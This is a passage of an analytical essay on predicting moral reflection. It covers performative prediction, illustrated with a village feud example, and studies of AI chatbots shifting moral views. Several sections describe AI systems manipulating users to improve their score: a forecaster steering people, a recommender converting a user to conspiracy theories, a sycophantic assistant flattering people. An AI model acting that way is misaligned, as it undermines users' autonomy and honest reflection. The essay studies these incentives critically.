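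We also cannot infer the baseline from the final forecast. If only 20 per cent of the villagers would have rejected feuds unassisted, but they responded to forecasts in the same way, the corrections would still end at 60 per cent. The final forecast does depend on how many people believe the system. If a randomly chosen half of the village ignored it and 45 per cent of that half rejected feuds, the share of the whole village rejecting feuds would be 0.375 + 0.25p, and the correct forecast would be 50 per cent.

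### Several forecasts that would each come true

People often respond more sharply when a forecast is near the halfway mark, because it changes which side they expect to win. This gives an S-shaped response. For example, suppose the share who reject feuds is:

- 0.1 + 0.5p if the forecast is below 40 per cent
- 2p − 0.5 if it is from 40 to 60 per cent
- 0.4 + 0.5p if it is above 60 per cent

Forecasts of 20, 50 and 80 per cent would now all come true. If the system first announces 45 per cent and keeps correcting itself, its forecasts go to 40, 30, 25 and 22.5 per cent, and end at 20. If it first announces 55 per cent, they go to 60, 70, 75 and 77.5, and end at 80. A 10-point difference in the first estimate therefore becomes a 60-point difference in what the village believes. The system settles on 50 per cent only if it starts there exactly, since a first announcement of 51 per cent leads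 to 52, 54, 58 and eventually 80.

A system that modeled this response accurately could announce any of the three forecasts and be right. Accuracy therefore can't determine which one to announce, and whoever chooses the forecast also chooses how many villagers give up feuds.

Keeping the forecast secret doesn't entirely remove this problem from extrapolated volition. One idealising condition is that people "knew more", and someone who knew everything would know what everyone else would conclude after reflection. If that knowledge affects people as the announcement does, the hypothetical villagers have three consistent sets of conclusions, even though nobody has told the real villagers anything. The modeller has to decide whether "knew more" includes knowing what others would conclude.

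For some patterns of response, no single forecast would come true. Suppose the system forecasts what share of people will reject feuds. If the forecast is below 50 per cent, everyone rejects them because they think the cause needs them, and if it is 50 per cent or more, nobody does. When the system announces 0 per cent, the result is 100 per cent. When it then announces 100 per cent, the result is 0, and the forecast keeps alternating. The 1954 argument doesn't apply because the response jumps at 50 per cent.

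### The general framework

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, extended these ideas to machine learning, where a model makes a separate prediction for each person. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from a fixed distribution. In *performative prediction*, the distribution D(θ) depends on θ, the settings of the model in use. If ℓ(z; θ) is the model's error on a data point z, a model can be good in two senses:

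- A *stable* model θ_S has the lowest average error of any model on D(θ_S), the data that its own use produces.
- An *optimal* model has the lowest average error when we judge each model θ on the data D(θ) that it would produce itself.

Retraining on the latest data can lead to a stable model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β.

Here ε limits how far the data can move when the model's settings change by one unit. The error function must be curved enough to have a clear minimum, and γ measures that curvature. Its slope must also not change too fast, and β limits the rate of change. If any of these conditions fails, retraining never settles in some cases.

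For squared error, γ and β are both 2, so ε must be less than 1. In our example, a one-point change in the forecast must move the village by less than one point. The first village moves by half a point, so retraining converges. In the middle of the S-shaped curve, the village moves by two points, which breaks the condition, and retraining moves the forecasts further from 50 per cent.

The framework assumes that using the same model twice produces the same data both times. This is doubtful for moral reflection. A villager who joined the majority last year may have made friends who also reject feuds, and she may not change back when the system lowers its forecast.

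Later work relaxes the conditions on how people respond. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) considers forecasts that influence outcomes but not the characteristics used to make the forecasts. He proves that a forecaster who may randomise can always find calibrated forecasts efficiently, even if people's responses change abruptly with the forecast. Calibrated forecasts here match outcomes on average, including within chosen groups of people. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) defines stability for mixtures of models as well as for single models.

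Perdomo also shows that a forecaster can be almost perfectly calibrated and still have a large error. In his example, an event is one percentage point more likely than the forecast if the forecast is 50 per cent or lower, and one point less likely if it is higher. A forecaster who switches at random between 50 per cent and slightly above it is almost perfectly calibrated, but the average squared error is about 0.25, the highest possible in this example. Always forecasting 0 per cent, or always 100 per cent, would reduce it to 0.01. Someone who saw only the calibrated forecasts and the outcomes might conclude that the forecasts had no influence.

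### Why accuracy can reward influence

In the village example, rewarding accuracy can end up rewarding influence. Suppose we score the forecast p against each villager, counting 1 for a villager who rejects feuds and 0 for one who doesn't. If a share q reject them, the average squared error is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². When q is 0.3 + 0.5p, this simplifies to 0.3 − 0.1p, which falls as p rises.

| Forecast | Share who reject feuds | Average squared error |
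|---|---|---|
| 45% | 52.5% | 0.255 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.200 |

The system gets its best score by announcing 100 per cent, even though this is 20 points too high, because the forecast makes the villagers more alike. If the village stayed at 60 per cent, a forecast of 100 per cent would have an error of 0.40, but the villagers' response to the forecast reduces the error to 0.20. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this *steering*, as opposed to *learning*.

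The score and the training method both affect which forecast the system makes. If we scored only the forecast for the whole village, 60 per cent would be best. Repeated retraining would also stop at 60 per cent, because each step fits the latest data and ignores how the next forecast will change them. The danger is greater if the system is trained by trial and error to improve the score it gets after people have responded, because such training can find the forecast of 100 per cent without anybody intending it.

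A system that talks to Fred every day can steer him in more ways than a public announcement can. Suppose its score depends on how well it predicts what he will want done about Steve a year from now. If he is equally likely to want revenge or mercy, its best forecast is 50 per cent for each, with an expected squared error of 0.25. If its conversations make him 95 per cent likely to want revenge, the expected error falls to about 0.05. Making him 95 per cent likely to want mercy would reduce it just as much. The system can therefore improve its score by pushing him towards whichever conviction is easier to produce, and it scores worse if its conversations leave him undecided.

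Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study a similar incentive in systems that try to satisfy people's preferences. In their example, a recommender system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. The first showing scores −100 because he dislikes it, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later showing scores +100. Over more than two steps, a system that maximises Bob's total satisfaction, judged at each step by the preferences he has then, does best by converting him.

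Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences would prevent this, but it would also hold him to those preferences, even if he started out as a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues also imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a man who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot might keep encouraging those patterns even if he would otherwise have come to question them. They compare eight possible objectives and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

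They also point out that the same numbers could describe a change most people would welcome. We could replace the conspiracy theories with arguments against blood feuds, which Fred hates hearing at first and later values. The mathematics would be identical, so the system can't use it to determine which influence to avoid. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) builds on this work by treating alignment as controlling how preferences develop over time. Kanwal and Tran want that development to be coherent, grounded in evidence, endorsed on reflection and protected from manipulation. A system would still need a test for endorsed change before it could meet those requirements.

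### Predicting the unassisted baseline

One remedy is to target the baseline. The system would then aim for 45 per cent in the first village, even if it expected the announcement to raise the share. This also stops Yudkowsky's recursion, because the system predicts what people would conclude if it never spoke or acted. The hypothetical villagers can still learn new facts and spend years thinking, as long as the facts don't include the forecast.

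To check the baseline, researchers must keep the forecast from part of the population. They could choose some villages at random to hear nothing and score the system only on those, so influencing the other villages would not improve its score. But the comparison fails if traders carry the forecast from village to village, and it gets harder to maintain as more people use the system. The public may also distrust a forecast of 45 per cent when 52.5 per cent of the people who heard it go on to reject feuds.

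Even a correct baseline may also be a poor guide to what the system should do now. People who have never lived with the system can't have learned from its mistakes, and they may not know what they would want from it. If the village would have collapsed into conflict without the system, the conclusions it would have reached in that world are a poor guide too.

The deeper objection is that no neutral baseline exists. Kanwal and Tran argue that people form their preferences through interaction with tools, media and institutions, so there may be no preferences free of such influence to recover. Without the system, Fred would still be influenced by his newspapers, his schooling and his aunt. It is also unclear whether an unassisted Fred may use other AI systems or a search engine, and each choice gives a different baseline.

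This is a good reason not to call any of the baselines Fred's true values. We can still measure the system's influence, because a controlled comparison needs only a specified alternative. If 45 per cent of people reject feuds in villages that have newspapers but no forecasts, and 60 per cent do in villages that have both, the forecasts account for the 15-point difference. A modeller could repeat the comparison with other alternatives, but somebody still has to decide which one matters for extrapolated volition.

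### Withholding forecasts

The system could also keep its forecasts secret. This works while nobody acts on them, but extrapolated volition is supposed to guide action. If the system stops the village from hanging Steve, people can guess what it predicted. Secrecy also keeps people from challenging the forecasts. As *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) points out, a model that is never used can't reach a stable fit with the people whose behavior it predicts.

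Withholding predictions would also suppress the warnings of future regret that Yudkowsky wanted. If the system tells Fred he will be horrified at having killed Steve, and Fred puts down the knife, the warning has worked by making the prediction false. Judging the system only on whether its announced predictions came true would penalize such warnings and so favor withholding them.

Yudkowsky considered a compromise in which one broad-minded person, a "Last Judge", looks at the extrapolated outcome and answers only yes or no. Very little of the forecast would then reach anyone else. But he worried about giving people of the past a veto over the future. An American from 1800 would be horrified by parts of America in 2000, and even many abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. A judge from Fred's village might similarly reject a future without feuds.

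### Penalising influence

A penalty for moving people away from the baseline can stop the steering by rewarding a false forecast, even though it seems less drastic than silence. Suppose we add λ times the distance between the share who reject feuds and 0.45 to the system's error, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ at 0.1, the best forecast to announce is still 100 per cent. With λ at 0.3, it is 30 per cent, which is false because announcing it leaves the share at 45 per cent.

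If the system may also stay silent and record a private forecast of 45 per cent, it does better still, with an error of 0.2475 and no penalty. A strong penalty on influence can therefore lead the system to withhold its forecasts. Carroll and colleagues found a similar problem with their most cautious objectives, under which inaction is the only optimal behaviour in many settings.

A simple penalty also treats all influence alike. It penalises truthfully telling Fred that the diamond is in box B as much as tricking him, because both change his choice equally. To exempt the true statement, the modeller would again need the test for endorsed change. Because the penalty measures distance from the baseline, every dispute about the baseline also applies to the penalty.

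Another option is to limit how far ahead the system plans. A system that considers only the next step would not show Bob conspiracy theories, because its calculation would include the immediate loss but none of the later gains. But Carroll and colleagues warn that a shorter horizon can create other incentives to influence people. A shorter horizon would also discourage an uncomfortable conversation that Fred might value for years.

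### Asking people which influence they accept

The system could ask people which kinds of influence they accept, rather than treating all influence alike. Before announcing anything, it could ask the villagers whether they want to know what their neighbours would come to believe. Fred might agree to hear new arguments but ask not to be told which side is winning. The penalty could then cover only the effects people haven't agreed to.

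The answers depend on when the system asks, as with the novel that turns its readers into egoists. Carroll and colleagues imagine a woman called Alice who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant is trained to maximise her future satisfaction, so it learns to soothe her worries about her health instead of improving her diet, and she ends up content with an outcome that might have horrified her at the start. A system rewarded for using only the influence people permit also has an incentive to change what they permit. Someone other than the system should therefore ask the questions, preferably before the system has had much contact with the people answering.

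Even that would not make the answers neutral. Kanwal and Tran describe such questioning as an intervention, because people often construct a preference when someone asks for it. Asking Fred whether he minds following the majority may make him notice for the first time that he follows it. This could be an improvement, but the questions would have somewhat changed the people whose unassisted views the system was meant to predict.

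The villagers may also disagree about what to permit. If Fred's aunt wants to hear the forecast and Fred doesn't, she may repeat it to him. Even if she keeps it to herself, hearing it may change how she argues with him, so one person's permission affects others who refused. The village would need a shared rule, and perhaps a way to revise it as the effects became clear.

*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) argues for continuing institutional involvement of this kind. It treats influence as a permanent condition of all applied machine learning and considers looking for an equilibrium the wrong response. In Fred's village, continuing involvement could mean an annual meeting where people compare the forecasts with what happened and decide whether to keep hearing them. But if the forecasts had already influenced most of the village, the people they had influenced would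 hold most of the votes.

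## Evidence that AI systems alter moral reflection

Researchers have begun to measure how much AI assistants change people's moral judgments. A modeller needs these measurements because many people already think through moral questions with an assistant, and what they say afterwards may differ from what they would have concluded alone.

### Two chatbots with opposite principles

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, built two chatbots from the language model GPT-4o, one instructed to reason from duties (a *deontological* view) and the other from consequences (a *utilitarian* one). In the first of three sessions, 124 people judged alone whether the harmful act in each of 20 dilemmas was appropriate. A week later, they discussed every dilemma with one of the chatbots, chosen at random, and then gave their own verdict. Two weeks later, they judged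 the dilemmas alone again.

A simple count of verdicts would have been hard to interpret, because someone who refuses to kill one person to save five may be firmly committed to the rule against killing or may just care little about the extra lives. Lyu and colleagues separated these two explanations with *process dissociation*, a method that Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski applied to moral dilemmas in 2013. In ten of the dilemmas, the harm does enough good that the rule against harm conflicts with the principle of doing the most good. In the other ten, a similar harm does too little good, so both principles favour rejecting it.

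Let U be the chance that concern for consequences settles a verdict, and D the chance that a rule against harm settles it when consequences haven't. Then

share of harms rejected when they do a lot of good = (1 − U)D

share of harms rejected when they do little good = U + (1 − U)D.

U is therefore the second share minus the first, and D is the first share divided by 1 − U. Suppose Fred and his aunt each reject five of the ten harms that do a lot of good. Fred rejects six of the other ten, and his aunt rejects all of them. U is 0.1 for Fred and 0.5 for his aunt, while D is 0.56 for Fred and 1 for her. She cares more than he does about both consequences and rules, though they rejected the same number of the harms that do a lot of good.

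The table shows the average scores after standardisation, with 0 close to the average for the whole study.

| | Before | Just after the conversations | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty score, duty chatbot | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Duty score, consequence chatbot | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Consequence score, duty chatbot | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Consequence score, consequence chatbot | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

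Each chatbot raised the score for its own principle and had no clear effect on the other score. Just after the conversations, the groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations on the duty score and 0.98 on the consequence score. Two weeks later, the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a random person from the duty group would have a higher duty score than a random person from the other group about 74 per cent of the time just after the conversations, and about 65 per cent of the time two weeks later.

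This first experiment had no group without an AI. Both groups judged the dilemmas three times, so repetition can't explain the gap between them, but we can't tell how far either group ended up from its unassisted baseline. Lyu and colleagues take the lasting gap as a sign that people had internalised the arguments. But the last session reused the same 20 dilemmas, so some participants may only have remembered their verdicts, and new dilemmas would have been a better test. GPT-4o is also an old model by now, and a current one might have a larger or smaller effect.

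### From dilemmas to policies

A second experiment, with 274 Americans, included a group that judged the dilemmas without an AI. Compared with that group, people who used the duty chatbot scored 0.77 standard deviations higher on duty and 0.75 lower on consequences. People who used the consequence chatbot scored 0.67 higher on consequences and about the same on duty. So both chatbots apparently moved people away from the baseline, at least for the rest of the session.

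Participants then rated 11 policies that their local government might enact, such as compulsory vaccination, freedom of choice on abortion and the torture of terrorists. The chatbots had not discussed policy. Lyu and colleagues estimated an *indirect effect*, which multiplies the chatbot's effect on a moral inclination by the association between that inclination and support for the policy. The duty chatbot's indirect effect was negative on agreement with 10 of the policies and on willingness to vote for all 11. On the seven-point agreement scale, it was −0.52 for abortion and −0.44 for vaccination. The consequence chatbot had no significant indirect effect on support for any policy.

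This is weaker evidence than the change in the dilemma scores. The researchers randomised which chatbot people used but not their moral inclinations, so the link between those inclinations and policy views is only a correlation. It is also strange that a stronger sense of duty went with opposition to both gun restrictions and torture. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who focus on duties would rather leave things as they are than share responsibility for a change that might be wrong. But every policy was a proposal for something new, and the duty chatbot had just argued against acting in 20 dilemmas, so some participants may have got used to answering no. Researchers could check this by asking half the participants about proposals to keep an existing policy.

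The dilemma results are still a problem for using an assistant to help Fred reflect. Two versions of one model moved similar people in opposite directions, like the speaker who could have talked Fred into either view. Fred's conclusion would therefore depend partly on a paragraph of instructions that he never saw, although the results don't prove that either chatbot manipulated anyone.

### How long the changes last

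Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, report shifts in a smaller study that were still present two weeks later. Their 53 participants rated how immoral various acts were from 1 to 9, then discussed some of them with a chatbot. The chatbot argued for leniency on acts a participant had first rated above 5 and for strictness on acts rated below 5. The high ratings fell from an average of 7.5 to 7.0 after the conversation and 6.8 two weeks later. Among the 26 people with low ratings, the average for those ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7.

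Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people are asked again, even without persuasion. If the ratings had a reliability of 0.7 and an average of 5.6, a rating of 7.5 would fall to about 6.9 and a rating of 3.2 would rise to about 3.9. The acts that people discussed with a neutral chatbot don't rule out this explanation, because their average rating started near the middle. Teng and colleagues say that further analyses did rule it out, and the low ratings rose more than this calculation predicts. A more convincing test would compare people who gave the same extreme first rating, with the chatbot trying to persuade only half of them.

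Participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the neutral one. The researchers infer that people didn't notice the attempt to influence them, but seem to have asked only how likeable and convincing each chatbot was. If the inference is right, asking Fred whether an assistant had swayed him would be a poor test for endorsed change. Asking was also a poor test for the people who defended answers that Hall and colleagues had reversed.

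The study with the longest follow-up measured political attitudes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The humans included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours, and earned bonuses for persuading people. The debaters raised agreement with a policy by 8.3 points out of 100 compared with a neutral chat, and the AI models raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who had opposed the policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person, depending on the type of persuader.

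Five to ten months later, the researchers questioned 2,782 of the participants again. The effect of the AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. A single conversation therefore probably has only a small effect on someone's politics months later. Nobody knows yet how daily conversations with an assistant would affect them, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave that question to future work.

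The researchers also looked for the source of the AI's advantage. The AI wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Across groups of persuaders, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion very well. The number of accurate claims predicted it less well. People could hardly tell which persuaders had made things up.

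For extrapolated volition, this matters more than who won. An assistant that gives Fred 37 claims for hanging Steve (about the average in the unconstrained AI's conversations) may change his mind just by the number of claims. That effect should disappear once he has heard everything, as should the effect of his cousins' one-sided arguments.

### Assistants that agree with the user

An assistant can also make reflection seem unnecessary. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied *sycophancy*, the tendency of language models to flatter people or agree with them too readily. They gave 11 models posts from a forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was at fault. When readers had blamed the person posting, the models on average told that person they were not at fault 51 per cent of the time.

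In one experiment, 800 people described a real conflict from their own lives to an AI over eight rounds of conversation. Half talked to a version that endorsed what they had done, and half to a version that didn't. On a seven-point scale, the first group rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. But they also rated their assistant's answers as better, trusted it more, and were more willing to use it again. Cheng, Lee and colleagues published a version of this research in 2026 that covers three experiments with 2,405 people, and reported that even a single exchange made people less willing to take responsibility.

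Everyone in the experiment with real conflicts talked to an AI, so the one-point gap doesn't show how certain people would have been after thinking about the conflict alone. The agreeable assistant may have made people more certain, the other may have made them less certain, or both. Cheng and colleagues found that the agreeable assistant mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. If Fred tells such an assistant about Steve, he may never have to imagine what Steve's mother would think.

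### Handing over moral judgments

Experiments like these can't show how often people ask an assistant to make moral judgments for them in ordinary life. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such requests in about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. They used an automated tool that classified and summarised the conversations without showing them to anyone. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic.

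They looked for three ways in which a conversation could leave a person worse placed to run their own life. In *reality distortion*, the person comes to believe something false. In *value judgment distortion*, they make judgments that don't reflect their own values, and in *action distortion*, they act against those values. A transcript rarely reveals what somebody's own values are, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for each kind. For value judgments, this meant how far the user handed the judgment to the assistant. Anthropic gives the rates in its summary of the research:

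| Potential for value judgment distortion | What the user does | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | Sometimes asks for the assistant's opinion on values, but keeps the final say | About 1 in 70 |
| Moderate | Regularly has the assistant decide what is right, or whether the user is a good person | About 1 in 210 |
| Severe | Systematically leaves moral judgment to the assistant | About 1 in 2,100 |

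Severe potential for reality distortion was more common, at about 1 in 1,300 conversations, and severe potential for action distortion was less common, at about 1 in 6,000. These rates are low, but if an assistant had 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 1 in 2,100 would amount to about 48,000 conversations a day. The risk was concentrated in personal matters. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three kinds of distortion.

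People who handed over moral judgments nearly always did so actively, by asking questions such as "am I wrong". The assistant often judged somebody's character in reply, calling a partner "toxic" or "manipulative", and users rarely objected. Among conversations that users chose to rate, Sharma and colleagues found that those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of positive ratings than average. An assistant trained on these ratings alone could therefore encourage people to hand over their judgment.

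The December sample contained no detected case of actual distortion in a user's value judgments. This is only slightly reassuring, because the method depended on signs such as regret in the same conversation, and someone whose values had changed without their noticing would have shown no such signs.

The rates are also approximate. A language model assigned the levels, and more than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's. But the scale was none, mild, moderate and severe, so a classifier that rated every conversation mild would also be within one level on all but the severe ones. The researchers warn against treating the figures as precise. Users of other assistants may also behave differently.

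### Whether helpful assistants are also influencing people

Other studies have found effects that most people would welcome. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against it using evidence tailored to their reasons. Their belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. If Fred believes that Steve poisoned the well, a conversation like this could give him the facts that "knew more" requires.

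The same method can also spread false beliefs. Hackenburg and colleagues cite 2026 work by Costello and others in which language models convinced people of conspiracy theories. Checking the claims would distinguish these two uses but, as with the egoist novel, wouldn't help with a conversation about whether revenge is ever justified.

AI has also helped groups to find common ground. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published tests of the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of a small group each wrote their opinion on a political question. A language model drafted possible group statements, a second model predicted how each member would rank them, and the system used these predictions to choose a statement that the whole group was likely to favour. The members then criticised the statement, and the system revised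 it. Over 5,000 people took part in the research. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards.

Such a mediator could help Fred understand what his aunt wants. But a system that looks for statements people will endorse may also find vague ones. The whole family might endorse "Steve must face justice" because Fred's aunt takes it to mean a trial and his cousins take it to mean a hanging. Researchers could test for this by asking each family member separately, a few weeks later, what they think the statement requires them to do.

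In a 2023 experiment by Lisa Argyle and colleagues, an AI assistant suggested more considerate ways to phrase messages in online arguments about gun control. People reported better conversations, but their views on gun policy did not change noticeably. An AI can also change how a group behaves without making any argument. Kanwal and Tran describe an experiment in which automated agents encouraged cooperation between selected pairs of people in a network, and cooperation rose across the whole network.

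One conversation with an assistant can both aid reflection and influence its result, so it is probably a mistake to sort assistants into those two categories. It is more useful to ask how much the result depends on the assistant. Suppose people each discuss Steve with one of several assistants, built by different companies and instructed only to inform them and help them think. The gap between the views people reach with different assistants would give a rough measure of how much the assistants' particular leanings contributed. Lyu and colleagues found a gap of about 0.9 standard deviations, but they had told their chatbots to take sides. The gap between assistants that aren't trying to persuade anyone would be more relevant to a model of Fred. Even if that gap were zero, all the assistants might lean the same way.

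### Answers that no longer record unassisted reflection

A model of moral reflection has to learn from what people write, and some of that writing now comes from AI. In 2023, Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West estimated that 33 to 46 per cent of online workers used a language model for a paid summarising task. The rate for moral questions could be lower, because summarising is easy to hand over. But in research published in 2025, Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero surveyed participants on an online research platform, and 34 per cent said they had used a language model to help answer open-ended survey questions. The share of answers written with AI is probably smaller, because the 34 per cent includes anyone who had ever used a model this way.

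Even a fairly small share of AI-written answers could bias a survey if the assistant leans one way. Suppose 100 people write about whether Steve deserves mercy. Of the 80 who write their own answers, half favour it. The other 20 paste in an assistant's answer, and 18 of those favour it. The survey then reports 58 per cent support, although only 50 per cent of those who wrote their own answers were in favour. A larger survey would reduce random error but not this bias. Zhang and colleagues also found that answers from language models were more alike than people's own, so a modeller who trained on them would tend to underestimate how much people's answers vary.

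Researchers can reduce this kind of contamination. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to stop people from pasting AI text into conversations. In a later study, Veselovsky and colleagues found that asking workers not to use language models, and making it harder to do so, roughly halved their use. Forum posts and essays are harder to protect. AI writes a growing share of social media posts, according to work that Hackenburg and colleagues cite.

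None of these measures helps if Fred types every word himself but worked out his view with an AI assistant the week before. He sincerely holds the view, and software that detects AI-written text would find nothing. This may already be common. Cheng and colleagues cite one survey in which nearly half of respondents under 30 had used AI for relationship advice, and another in which 30 per cent of teenagers said they talked to an AI instead of a person for "serious conversations".

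A model trained on such answers might predict accurately what people conclude in a world full of assistants. Its predictions would include whatever the assistants contributed, so it would be wrong to report them as the unassisted baseline. To isolate that contribution, researchers would need to record which assistants people had used and what they had discussed, and compare these people with volunteers randomly assigned to go without assistants for several months. Even then, arguments could spread between the groups, as forecasts do when traders carry them between villages. Fred could go without an assistant and still hear the arguments of his aunt's assistant from her.

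## Whether existing data could validate the model

AI-influenced answers are a problem for testing a model as well as for training it, because a test needs a record of what people concluded. We can check a prediction of what Fred will say about Steve after ten minutes' thought by asking him then, but we will never have a record of what he would say after fifty years of growing up with less hatred and more neurons.

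| Test | What counts as the right answer | Data that exist | What a pass would license |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments after minutes of thought | What the same people say once they have thought | Evans and colleagues' quick and slow judgments, nearly all about facts | Forecasts of brief reflection on similar questions |
| Randomised interventions over days or weeks | Later answers in each group | The meat-ethics classes, the Dallas weekend, conversations with chatbots | Forecasts of how similar people respond to similar interventions |
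| Panels over years | The same people's later answers | The General Social Survey and longer panels | Forecasts of ordinary change |
| Past moral change, predicted from earlier records | Later polls and writings | Gallup polls from 1935, the General Social Survey from 1972, older books and newspapers | Forecasts of where a society's opinions are heading |
| Conclusions no person has yet reached | Nobody knows | None | Nothing, since no one can score the forecast |

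The tests are listed from least to most distant, but the later ones aren't always closer to extrapolated volition. A weekend of balanced argument in Dallas resembles Yudkowsky's conditions more than ten ordinary years do. A model could do well on the panels just by predicting that people will keep their settled attitudes, which they mostly do, and still be unable to predict how Fred would respond to a good argument for mercy.

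### Skill against a forecast of no change

Because most people keep most of their views, a useful score has to measure improvement over the forecast that nobody changes:

skill = 1 − (model's error ÷ error of the no-change forecast).

Skill is 1 for a perfect model, 0 for one that does as well as the no-change forecast, and negative for one that does worse.

Suppose 10 out of 100 villagers change their answer about Steve after a month of discussion. A forecast that everyone is certain to repeat their first answer has a mean squared error of 0.10. Giving each person a 90 per cent chance of repeating it reduces the error to 0.09, a skill of 10 per cent that requires no knowledge of any individual villager. The no-change forecast should therefore include this hedge from the start.

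Suppose a model gives each of ten villagers an even chance of changing, and five of them do. It gives each of the other 90 a chance of about 6 per cent, and five of them change too. Its error is 0.072, so its skill against the hedged forecast is 20 per cent. The model has learned something about who changes, even though only half of the ten changed and it gave a low chance to half of the people who did.

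Some of those ten changes may be noise. People in the kidney studies departed from their usual answer to divisive questions 10 to 18 per cent of the time with nobody trying to persuade them. Extreme ratings also tend to drift towards the middle. A group that gets no arguments will show both effects, so the no-change forecast should use that group's results, along with the average of several earlier answers from each person. Otherwise the model gets credit for predicting that people who gave an unusual answer will return to their usual one.

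### What a randomised trial leaves unknown

Random assignment deals with noise and drift, but it compares groups and can't show what would have happened to one person. Suppose researchers randomly give half of a very large village an argument against blood feuds. Afterwards, 40 per cent of those who didn't hear it endorse a norm against feuds, and 60 per cent of those who did. The argument raised support by 20 points. It is tempting to conclude that it turned 20 per cent of the village into endorsers, but these two villages would both produce the same result:

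| What villagers would do | Village 1 | Village 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Endorse the norm with or without the argument | 40% | 0% |
| Endorse it only if they hear the argument | 20% | 60% |
| Endorse it only if they don't hear the argument | 0% | 40% |
| Reject it either way | 40% | 0% |

In both villages, 40 per cent of people endorse the norm without hearing the argument and 60 per cent endorse it after hearing it. In the first village, the argument persuades 20 per cent of people to endorse the norm and nobody to reject it. In the second, it reverses everyone's view. The share of people the argument would turn into endorsers can therefore be anywhere from 20 per cent, the smallest share that explains the increase, to 60 per cent, the share who endorse the norm after hearing it. A larger trial would measure the two endorsement rates more precisely but would not narrow this range.

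This matters for Fred if he was in the group that heard nothing and he rejects the norm. The chance that he would have endorsed it after hearing the argument is 20 out of 60 (one third) in the first village and 60 out of 60 in the second. This chance is an individual counterfactual, and the trial is consistent with any value from one third to certainty. The researchers can't settle it by giving Fred the argument now and withholding it later, because he can't unhear it.

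Extra assumptions narrow the range, and each of them could be wrong:

- If the argument puts nobody off, the share is exactly 20 per cent. This is the usual assumption and often a doubtful one, since some people resent being lectured.
- If it puts off at most 5 per cent of the village, the share is between 20 and 25 per cent.
- If people who would endorse the norm without the argument are at least as likely as others to endorse it with the argument, the share is at most 36 per cent (0.6 × 0.6).

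Asking everyone beforehand also helps, and requires no assumption about how the argument works. Suppose 60 per cent of the villagers reject the norm at the start. Of these, 10 per cent later endorse it without the argument and 45 per cent with it. Of the 40 per cent who endorse it at the start, 85 per cent still do without the argument and 82.5 per cent with it. The totals are again 40 and 60 per cent. If we calculate the range separately for each group and combine the results, we find that the argument would turn between 21 and 33 per cent of the village into endorsers. For a randomly chosen villager who didn't hear the argument and later rejects the norm, the chance that it would have won them over is now between 35 and 55 per cent.

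More questions about each person could narrow the range further, and a model that predicted everyone's answers under both conditions almost perfectly would nearly eliminate it. But if people are as changeable as those in these studies, much of the range will probably remain.

### Predicting the past

Trials that last for decades are impractical, so a modeller might test the model on history instead. The modeller would give the model only what people wrote before some date, have it forecast how their moral views would change, and compare the forecast with what happened. A modeller could test a model built in 2026 on a hundred-year forecast right away by setting the cutoff at 1926.

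In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built an early version of such a test. They collected texts from the thirteenth to the twenty-first century and trained a language model on each century's texts to stand in for the people of that time. They used each model's answers to thousands of questions to describe its values along 19 dimensions. One of their tests rewarded an algorithm for adopting values close to those of later centuries.

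Some of the algorithms followed the values of the century they had reached, in effect forecasting no change, and others extended the trend from earlier centuries. With one common method of training on people's preferences, the best extrapolating algorithm scored 29.5 and the best no-change algorithm scored 23.3. With another method, the no-change algorithm scored slightly higher, 31.7 to 31.3. Extending the trend therefore did not consistently beat forecasting no change. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory and report that their models reflected historical trends in values only to a limited degree.

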